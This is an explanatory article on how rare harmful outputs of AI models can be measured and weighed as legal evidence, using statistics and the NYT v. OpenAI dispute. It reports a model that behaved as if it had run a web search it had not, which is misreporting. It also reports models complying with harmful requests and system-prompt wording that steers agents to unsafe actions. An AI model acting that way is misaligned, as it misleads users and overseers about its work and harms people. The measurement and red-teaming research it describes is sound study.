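# Rare harmful AI outputs as evidence in court and in regulation

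## What is a rare harmful output, and what can it be used to prove?

A rare harmful output is a response that a generative AI model gives only occasionally and that hurts someone, breaks the law, or is alleged to do either. Examples include instructions for building a weapon, a false statement that a named person committed a crime, and a newspaper article copied word for word. There is no agreed threshold for "rare", and the rates that come up in practice range from a few in a hundred down to one in tens of millions.

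Courts and regulators increasingly have to decide how much weight to give rare harmful outputs as evidence. This is hard because the same model usually answers the same request harmlessly. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer shows one of an enormous number of answers it could have given, unlike a photograph of a cracked brake pipe, which shows a lasting fact about a car.

### How a model draws an output

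A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, go through a single step. The model takes in the prompt, meaning everything it has in front of it before it answers, and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

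Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. The program then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random with these probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again.

In their toy example, a customer-service system chooses among four next moves with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the highest-scoring move (looking up the order) has a probability of 63.7%, and the lowest-scoring move (denying the request) has a probability of 1.9%. So the system denies the request about one time in fifty, even though nothing about the customer or the model has changed.

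One unlikely token matters because every later token depends on it. Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request by starting a refusal with probability 0.9999 and a helpful answer with probability 0.0001. Once it has started the helpful answer, it will most likely continue it. If the same prompt is sent 10,000 times, the expected result is 9,999 refusals and one set of instructions.

Real models do behave like this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one. For the safest of the five, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.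 The higher figures may be somewhat inflated, because another language model judged the answers, and over 10,000 answers even a very low rate of false alarms would cause some requests to be counted wrongly.

### What changes the odds

Temperature is the most direct control. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the chance of a denied request falls to 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at 2. Some systems also set the probability of all but the few most likely tokens to zero.

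In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four small models, across four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a refusal in one run and a partial or full answer in another. Higher temperatures made the results less consistent, but the models fully complied least often at the highest temperature, perhaps because their answers were less coherent.

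A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely token and should in theory give the same answer every time. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,000 runs of one question about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on other users' traffic. Batch size changes the order of the arithmetic, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

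Hidden instructions can change the odds of a harmful output much more. Most products put a standing text, the system prompt, before whatever the user types, and companies rarely publish it, as *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) notes. *History Anchors* (2026) tested models on 100 scenarios in which an assistant had already taken three harmful steps, and asked them to choose the next one. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe action. After the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt asking for consistency with the earlier behavior, the same models chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time. The scenarios were built to be tempting, so the size of the increase doesn't predict what would happen in ordinary use, but it does show that a failure rate applies to a model together with its instructions. Instructions that urge caution may make a model better at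 telling dangerous requests from safe ones, or only more likely to refuse both. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports mainly the second effect.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how the user words the request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without adding any trick. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from just under one in a million to 19% with the worst rephrasing.

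Filters come last. They are separate programs that block a prompt or an output. If a model produces something harmful once in 10,000 outputs and a filter catches 99 out of 100 of those, users see one harmful output in a million. A stricter filter catches more harmful outputs but also blocks more harmless ones. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) advises developers to measure both effects.

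### Failure rates and their denominators

A failure rate is the number of harmful outputs divided by the total number of outputs, conversations or requests counted. This total is the denominator, and the rate is meaningless without it.

The copyright litigation of The New York Times and other news publishers against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows why. The parties dispute how often the chatbot regurgitates articles, meaning that it reproduces text from its training word for word. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief dated September 4, gives several answers.

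| What the experts counted | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim regurgitations in real use | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24, or 0.00012% |
| Regurgitations in a test with prompts about 710 articles and other works | More than 68,000 outputs | 0 |
| Text recovered by adversarial prompting (deliberate attempts to provoke a failure), with over 9,400 prompts | The content of 19 works | 2.3% on average |
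| Works that three publisher groups' experts partly extracted, with over 250 million prompts | Those publishers' works in the case | Under 2.6% |

The 2.3% and the 0.00012% measure different things, so they don't conflict. The 2.3% is a share of the text of selected works, recovered through deliberate attempts to extract it, while the 0.00012% is a share of conversations, most of which had nothing to do with news.

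The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations do not relate to their claims. If all 24 regurgitations fall among the remaining conversations, which number fewer than 2,000, the failure rate is above 1.2%, more than ten thousand times the figure in the brief. Both calculations are correct. The brief's figure is the chance that a conversation picked at random from the sample contains a copied passage, while the 1.2% covers only conversations already singled out as relevant to infringement, where a higher rate is expected. The underlying numbers come from one party, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling.

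The numerator also needs checking. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter, computes one rate over 720 prompts labeled harmful and another over 250 harmless ones. It counts a harmful prompt as "answered" if the reply got past both the filter and a keyword search for refusals. The paper warns that an "answered" prompt is not confirmed harm, since a reply can lack the usual refusal words and still contain nothing dangerous.

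### One in a million, a million times a day

Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and people send a million queries a day. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day. That is an average. If the queries are independent of one another, the chance of at least one on a given day is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. On the other 37% of days there are none, and on about 26% of days there are two or more. Over a week the chance of at least one is 99.9%. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote but put the expression above at roughly 1, which mixes up the expected number with the probability. The two are close only when the expected number is far below one.

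*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the worry that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information across billions of requests. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a developer who tests the model 10,000 times before release has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At a billion queries a day, the same model would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs daily. Researchers have ways of estimating such rates without waiting for the failures to happen.

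### Recorded outputs, tests and logs

The evidence comes in three forms. The simplest is a recorded output, such as a screenshot or a saved conversation. An authentic record proves that the event happened, but it usually leaves out the hidden instructions, settings and model version. Hydari and Iqbal point out that replaying an incident requires a record of the original context and settings.

In a test, the tester sends chosen prompts to the model and counts the results. The tester knows the exact denominator and can repeat the test, though the prompts may look nothing like what real users type. Sending each prompt only once can also mislead. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 92.5% of the time. A test run after the event may reach a different version of the model, because providers can silently put a new version behind an old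 name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns.

Logs are a company's stored records of real conversations, and a sample of them comes closest to showing what users received. They can't show how a model would respond to a dangerous prompt that nobody sent. Outsiders may need a court order to see them. OpenAI proposed to search its 20 million conversations and hand over only those involving the publishers suing it, but a federal judge upheld orders to produce the full set, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. With only the search results, the publishers could not have checked for themselves what share of the conversations involved them.

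### What a court needs before it finds a fact

A standard of proof tells a court how strong the evidence must be. Ross describes the two main standards in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024). In most civil cases, such as a claim for compensation, the claimant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities, which lawyers commonly read as "more likely than not". In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This is harder because a person can think something is more likely than not and still reasonably doubt it. A stricter standard means that courts find against fewer innocent people but let off more guilty ones.

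The standard of proof applies to the fact in dispute and is easily confused with the failure rate. A tester with enough data might prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model fails once in a million outputs. Taken alone, that finding means the chance that any one output was harmful is one in a million, far below the 50% a civil claimant has to exceed. A claimant with an authentic saved conversation may exceed 50% easily, however low the failure rate.

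Statistical evidence is about how often something happens in a group of cases, while individualized evidence is tied to the event in dispute. Ross illustrates statistical evidence with a well-known puzzle. A bus injures a pedestrian, nobody knows whose bus it was, and the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that route. The figure seems to satisfy "more likely than not", yet many people are reluctant to hold the company liable on that figure alone. Philosophers and lawyers still disagree about whether this reluctance is justified. Testimony from a witness who read the name on the side of the bus would be individualized evidence, even though witnesses are sometimes wrong. A failure rate is statistical evidence, and it is usually far lower than 75%.

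### Five things the evidence might prove

If a model generates, once in a million queries, a false statement that a named person has a criminal conviction, that rate can be strong evidence for one proposition and weak evidence for another.

The first proposition is that the model gave this output to this person. Suppose a job applicant says that a recruiter's chatbot invented a conviction, but nobody kept the conversation. The rate at which the chatbot does this helps the applicant very little, because it shows that the event was possible but, without other evidence, very unlikely. A saved copy of the conversation would be much stronger evidence.

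A rare output can also prove that the model is able to produce it. One authentic example is enough, and the rate hardly matters. The publishers' experts needed more than 250 million prompts, as well as configurations that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have, to extract parts of some articles, but the extracts prove that the model could produce them under those conditions.

Someone may instead want to prove that the model produces a harmful output often enough to matter. The rate is then the main evidence, but it has to be considered together with how much the model is used and how serious the harm is. A thousand false reports of criminal convictions a day would be far more serious than a thousand curt replies. OpenAI cites its figure of 24 regurgitations in 20 million conversations to argue the opposite, that copying is too rare to count against it.

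Fourth, a rare harmful output can help prove that the developer knew, or should have known, about a fault. Proving knowledge depends on showing who had the information and when. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update on July 7, 2025, added outdated instructions to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and changed its behavior for 16 hours. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the team said it first saw the bad responses on the morning of July 8, when the update was still live. That is direct evidence of knowledge, which a failure rate could not provide. The rate does matter to whether the developer should have known, because almost any serious test would reveal a fault that appears once in a hundred tries, while 10,000 trials would probably miss one that appears once in a million.

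The fifth proposition is that a public claim about the model was false. If the company advertised that its chatbot never invents convictions, one authentic output containing an invented conviction is enough to prove the claim false. But if the company advertised that this happens "extremely rarely", the one-in-a-million figure is its best defense.

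## How are very small failure rates measured, and how certain are they?

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to count the harmful outputs in a sample. When failures are rare, the count is so small that chance can easily double it or reduce it to zero. A tester who finds one harmful output in 10,000 might have found none or three in another sample of the same size from the same model.

### Intervals around a small count

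A confidence interval is a range of rates that fit the count reasonably well. For a test of 10,000 independent outputs, the standard exact method gives these 95% intervals:

| Harmful outputs counted | Failure rate in the test | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00025% to 0.056% | 220 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.006% to 0.088% | 14 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% | 3.8 |
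| 100 | 1% | 0.81% to 1.2% | 1.5 |

The relative width of a 95% confidence interval depends almost entirely on the number of harmful outputs found. Ten in 10,000 and ten in 10 million both give an upper bound nearly four times the lower bound, so a large sample doesn't by itself make a rate precise. The 24 regurgitations in OpenAI's 20 million conversations are consistent with a true rate of about 15 to 36 per 20 million, if the sample was random and the search missed nothing.

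The formula taught in most introductory courses, the rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable when a test finds very few failures. For one failure in 10,000, it puts the lower end of the interval below zero. For no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) avoided intervals of this type for probabilities close to zero and resampled their data 5,000 times instead. Resampling doesn't help with a count of zero either, because a sample without failures only yields more samples without failures.

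The "95%" describes the method. If many testers ran the same test and each computed an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Saying that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside one particular interval would require an assumption about which rates were likely before the test. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US judges, criticizes its previous edition for a related mistake. *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* reports that a chapter in the previous edition had suggested that the results of 95% of repeated studies would fall inside the interval from the study before the court.

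### What a clean test proves

Suppose a test of $n$ outputs finds no failures. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 10,000 outputs gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. On a service with a million queries a day, that rate would mean 300 harmful outputs daily. To push the bound down to one in a million, a tester needs three million outputs without a failure.

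Drug researchers have used the rule for decades because a trial of 1,500 patients can easily miss a side effect that later harms thousands. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials that report no adverse events, but only after considering how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the upper bound can also make a side effect nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. If a chatbot passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, which reflects the small number of tests and is not an estimate that it fails once in a hundred times.

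For courts, the closest precedent comes from forensic science. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods such as fingerprint and firearm comparison and recommended reporting the upper 95% bound on their error rates. For a study with no false matches in 100 tries, four accepted formulas give bounds between 1.9% and 3.2%. PCAST considered any of the four acceptable for telling a jury that the rate "might be as high as" the resulting figure. That phrase is useful, but the report's appendix that uses it also says there is a 5% chance that the true value exceeds the bound, which is the mistake described above.

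### When 10,000 outputs are not 10,000 trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and testers often break that assumption by sending a few prompts many times. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts, samples 100 outputs for each, and finds all 10,000 harmless. The 0.03% bound applies to the model's average failure rate on those 100 prompts, but not to its failure rate on prompts in general, because the tester has tried only 100 of them. If one prompt in 200 reliably triggers a harmful answer, the real failure rate would be 0.5%, about 17 times the supposed bound. A random set of 100 prompts would contain none of those harmful prompts 61% of the time, and sampling more outputs per prompt would not help.

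Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of outputs per prompt, and $\rho$ measures how strongly outputs to the same prompt resemble each other in being harmful or harmless. At $\rho = 0$, the 10,000 outputs count as 10,000 independent ones. At $\rho = 0.1$ they are equivalent to about 917 independent outputs, and at $\rho = 1$ to only 100. With 917, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 0.33% on the failure rate. A tester who has seen no failures has little basis for estimating $\rho$, so using more prompts is safer. Repeated outputs are still the right choice for measuring how the model answers one particular prompt.

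Errors have also clustered in forensic evidence. In a study of firearm examiners that Kaye discusses, examiners wrongly matched cartridge cases from different guns in 22 of 1,443 comparisons, a rate of 1.52% with an interval of 0.96% to 2.30%. The interval assumes that the comparisons are independent, but a few examiners made 20 of the 22 errors. The average rate is therefore too low for those examiners and too high for the rest.

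Failures cluster in time as well. A faulty update like the one that changed Grok's behavior for 16 hours can produce a burst of harmful outputs that a test a week earlier would have missed. Rates also drift without such incidents. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and its successor. They suspect that changes to the system prompt explain some of this variation. A confidence interval calculated from one week's data doesn't account for this drift.

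### False alarms outnumber the real cases

Nobody can read 10 million outputs, so testers rely on a classifier, a program that labels each output as harmful or harmless. Today it is usually another language model. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the classifier catches every harmful output, but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. In 10 million outputs it flags the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The share of correct flags is

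$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r+f(1-r)} = \frac{0.000001}{0.000001+0.0001\times 0.999999} \approx 1\%$$

where $r$ is the failure rate, $s$ the share of harmful outputs the classifier catches, and $f$ its false alarm rate. Someone who took the flags at face value would report a failure rate about 100 times too high. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be as low as the failure rate itself, one in a million.

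Subtracting the expected number of false alarms still leaves the estimate unreliable. If the tester knows the false alarm rate only to within 20%, that number could be anywhere from 800 to 1,200, a range far wider than the 10 real cases being estimated. The practical solution is for people to read all 1,010 flagged outputs, which is manageable.

Reviewing flagged outputs does not reveal the harmful ones that the classifier missed. Random checks of the unflagged outputs are impractical at these rates, because a reviewer might read a million of them to find one that is harmful. Testers can instead give the classifier outputs already known to be harmful and see how many it catches. The miss rate and the false alarm rate both matter, because a classifier that hardly ever flags anything can have a low false alarm rate and still miss most harmful outputs. Studies of hair comparison show the same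 problem. In an old study, an examiner made 370,230 comparisons and found only nine pairs that could not be told apart, but the examiner knew that every pair came from two different people. In a later study with a similar design, which PCAST also describes, two examiners made no false matches, but when given 15 pairs of hairs that each came from the same person, each examiner matched only two of the 15 pairs.

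### Ten thousand answers to the same request

The most extensive published count of rare harmful answers is the one by Angell and colleagues, who compared one answer per request at temperature zero with 10,000 sampled at temperature 1. Their 313 requests come from StrongREJECT, a public set of test questions, and the sampling produced more than three million answers per model. These are the results for all five models:

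| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the percentage of answers that were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B's 74.0% is therefore compatible with an overall failure rate as low as 0.0074%. The two columns also differ in temperature, so the larger number of answers may not explain the whole rise.

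The number of answers a tester samples per request can change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when few answers were sampled per request, but to more requests when about 1,000 were sampled. Comparing two products on one answer per prompt could therefore misidentify the safer one for a service that gets the same question thousands of times.

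A language model judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. One answer that scored 0.75 included a warning that forging a passport is illegal, followed by the general steps. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000 would flag at least one answer for about 18% of requests even if every answer were harmless. That error rate alone could produce Olmo's 17.9%. It could not produce the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, which would require wrongly flagging about one harmless answer in 7,400. So if the judge was about equally reliable on all five models, most of the rise for Llama is real, while Olmo's may not be.

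### Making the rare outputs common, then correcting for it

At one failure in 10,000, a tester needs about 100,000 outputs to see ten failures. Importance sampling is a way to get by with far fewer. The tester builds an altered version of the model that misbehaves often, samples from that version, and then gives each harmful output a weight to correct for how much likelier the alteration made it. The estimated failure rate is

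$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of outputs sampled, $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write output $x_i$, $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the altered one would, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise.

For example, a model might have only two harmful answers to a request, A with probability 0.00002 and B with probability 0.00008. Its failure rate is then 0.0001, or one in 10,000, and an ordinary sample of 500 outputs would contain no failures 95% of the time. If the altered model gives A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.4, about 250 of 500 outputs from it will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002 (0.00002/0.1 for A and 0.00008/0.4 for B). The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's failure rate.

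The method fails when the altered model rarely produces the most common type of harmful output. Suppose it gives A half the time but B only once in 1,000 outputs. A sample of 500 then has a 61% chance of containing no B, in which case the estimate is about 0.00002, five times too low. If the sample contains one B, its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.00018. These errors average out over many repetitions, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but a court usually sees only one run.

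Angell and colleagues built their altered models by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They partly removed this pattern while the model wrote, which weakened its tendency to refuse. To keep the altered model close enough to the original for stable weights, they either blended the two token by token or let the original take over after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain counting but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. Around 500 were enough for a rate near one in 10,000.

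They ran a similar check on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make things up, such as one about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", which doesn't exist. Importance sampling did at least as well as plain counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behavior. The result is relevant to false statements about people, which also usually come from innocent questions.

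The estimates are less certain for lower failure rates. The researchers checked them against 10,000 plain samples and left out requests where those samples contained no failure, so the comparison provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000. For example, they estimate that Phi-4's failure rate on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender is 5 in a trillion, which is far too low for their counts to confirm.

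Rewording the same question to ask for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender" raised Phi-4's estimated failure rate by a factor of 300 million, to 0.15%. That factor is only as reliable as the tiny estimate it starts from, but plain sampling also shows that rewording has a large effect. On 100 requests, with 100 answers each, the share of requests that got a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst of 25 rewordings. For Phi-4 it rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5 7B from 17% to 64%. Some of the rewordings softened the request, including one that removed a user's admission that they wanted to "trick" a shop into a refund. Still, a failure rate for one exact wording is a poor guide to how the model handles the topic.

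All five models are small and have freely available weights, the numbers set during training. The method needs those weights, so an outside expert can't run it on a closed commercial model without the developer's help. The tests also used single questions and models that don't reason at length before answering. The percentages therefore can't be used as the failure rate of a large commercial chatbot, which may be much lower or, with different instructions, higher.

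More recent work measures lower rates, on equally small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the model by retraining its weights to make a chosen event more likely. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting, even including the computation used for retraining. The estimates were still imprecise. With 128 outputs per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. At that precision, a reported rate of one in a billion could mean a true rate anywhere from one in 60 million to one in 16 billion.

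### From a test to a billion queries

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will fail on prompts that users have not sent yet. In 2024, Wu and Hilton made an early attempt at a narrow version of this problem by estimating how often a model's most likely next token would be one particular token, over randomly generated prompts.

Jones and colleagues extended the idea to dangerous instructions and other harmful behavior. For each test query, they measured the probability that a single output would be harmful. They then tracked how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added queries, which lets a tester forecast the risk for larger numbers of queries without having seen a harmful output. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks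 by another quarter with every tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries has a probability of about one in 32,000, and the riskiest of a million about one in 340.

In general, the method gives each query a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is its probability of a harmful output, and assumes that for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The researchers fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. They could measure tiny probabilities because in most experiments they tracked one fixed harmful sentence, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This leaves out every other way of giving the same dangerous advice.

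With tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sampled full answers and checked them for key words, had an average error of only a factor of about 1.5. But the test and deployment queries always came from the same source. Angell and colleagues also reported accurate forecasts, but they used a random 30% of their reworded requests to predict results for the other 70%, so rewordings of the same request were almost certainly in both groups.

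Forecasting is harder with real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the Jones method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They attribute such errors partly to kinds of prompt too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion queries will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on the rare ones, fitting a different curve won't fix the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall on the fitted line.

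Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more direct approach. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after the new model's release. In 60 later comparisons across three models, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 involved using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They mainly blame differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they believe they can largely fix.

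Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The simulation did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. The same automated graders produced both the forecast and the later count, so comparing the two can't reveal an error that the graders made both times. The simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

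Outsiders can also estimate these rates, though less precisely. When the same team started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to help a claimant's expert who can access the model but not the company's logs.

### What a court should see beside a quoted rate

Suppose an expert testifies that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 50,000 conversations. If this rests on one case in 50,000 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about one in 2 million to one in 9,000. If it rests on 400 cases in 20 million, the interval runs only from one in 55,000 to one in 45,000. The raw count and the denominator belong next to the rate, with the interval and the method behind it. The National Academies' manual prompts judges to ask how big the base of a percentage is, how the researchers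 selected what they measured, and whether the measurement was reliable and valid. For a failure rate, that means asking for:

- the number of different prompts, users and days behind the outputs, and how the tester chose them (whether they resemble real use is a separate dispute);
- the model version, settings, system prompt and filters;
- the definition of "harmful", the classifier's false alarm and miss rates on similar outputs, and the number of flagged outputs that a person read;
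- the treatment of undecided cases, since PCAST gives the example of 1,000 tests with 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches, where the error rate is 1% of all tests but 100% of those that gave an answer;
- every test the party ran, because a model that fails 0.03% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 separate tests of 10,000 outputs without a failure;
- for importance sampling, the number of harmful outputs behind the estimate and whether a few large weights dominate it;
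- for a forecast, how the same method's earlier forecasts turned out.

The court also has to choose which end of the interval to use. Each side should have to make its case with the end that favors it least, which is the upper end for a developer who argues that failures are rare and the lower end for a claimant who argues that they are common. With one harmful output in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, and it's quite possible that neither side can make its case.

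## Which conversations count as a model's typical behaviour?

Whether a failure rate describes a model's typical behaviour depends on which conversations it is calculated from. The two sides of a lawsuit rarely want to include the same ones, and the parties have argued at length about this in The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023.

Four other news groups have since sued, and one federal court in New York hears the cases together. The groups are the owners of the New York Daily News and seven other papers, the publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. Together, the five plaintiffs claim rights to more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. They say OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT passes copied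 text on to users.

OpenAI's main defense is fair use, a rule of US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Among other things, a court considers what the copying was for and whether it harms the market for the original. A chatbot that regularly reproduced newspaper articles would compete with newspapers, so OpenAI's defense is stronger if its chatbot almost never does this.

### What the experts counted

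On September 4, 2026, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts aren't really in dispute. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the rate its own expert found in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and the rates it attributes to the publishers' experts. The last column of this table converts each rate into a count per 20 million.

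| Whose expert | Verbatim regurgitation rate, according to OpenAI | Per 20 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

A count of regurgitations can't be 0.4, so the two lowest rates must have a different denominator. They would fit 9 and 2 cases in 108 million conversations, a total that appears elsewhere in the brief.

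If each of the publishers' experts looked only for their own client's articles, the four rates cover different articles and should be added together. The sum is 0.00014%, close to the 0.00012% from OpenAI's expert. Both figures lie inside the 95% interval for 24 events, roughly 0.00008% to 0.00018%. On OpenAI's account, then, the experts barely disagree about how many verbatim copies the logs contain. The remaining dispute is over which conversations they searched and what they counted as a copy.

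The brief uses a narrow definition, counting only "verbatim" regurgitation. The longest matches it reports are 29 and 43 words, a sentence or two of an article, and the passage with the rates gives no minimum length for a match. The Times also complains of close summaries, but the 24 would not include a lightly reworded paragraph. OpenAI answers that nobody owns facts, and cites an earlier ruling in the case that works aren't "substantially similar" (the legal test for copying) when they share only facts and ideas. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that any claim about a particular output would need its own analysis. So the number of infringing outputs could be higher than 24, or lower if a court decides that 29 words are too few to infringe.

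OpenAI's expert also found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 test outputs. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.0044%, or one in 23,000, with 95% confidence. That bound is 37 times the rate from the logs, so the test is consistent with that rate but far too small to confirm it.

The prompts behind those outputs covered only 710 randomly chosen works, with about 96 outputs for each. Because a model may have memorized some articles and not others, it is safer to count each work as one trial, which gives an upper bound of 0.42% of works. The models might therefore reliably regurgitate as many as about 45,000 of the 10.8 million works in answer to such prompts.

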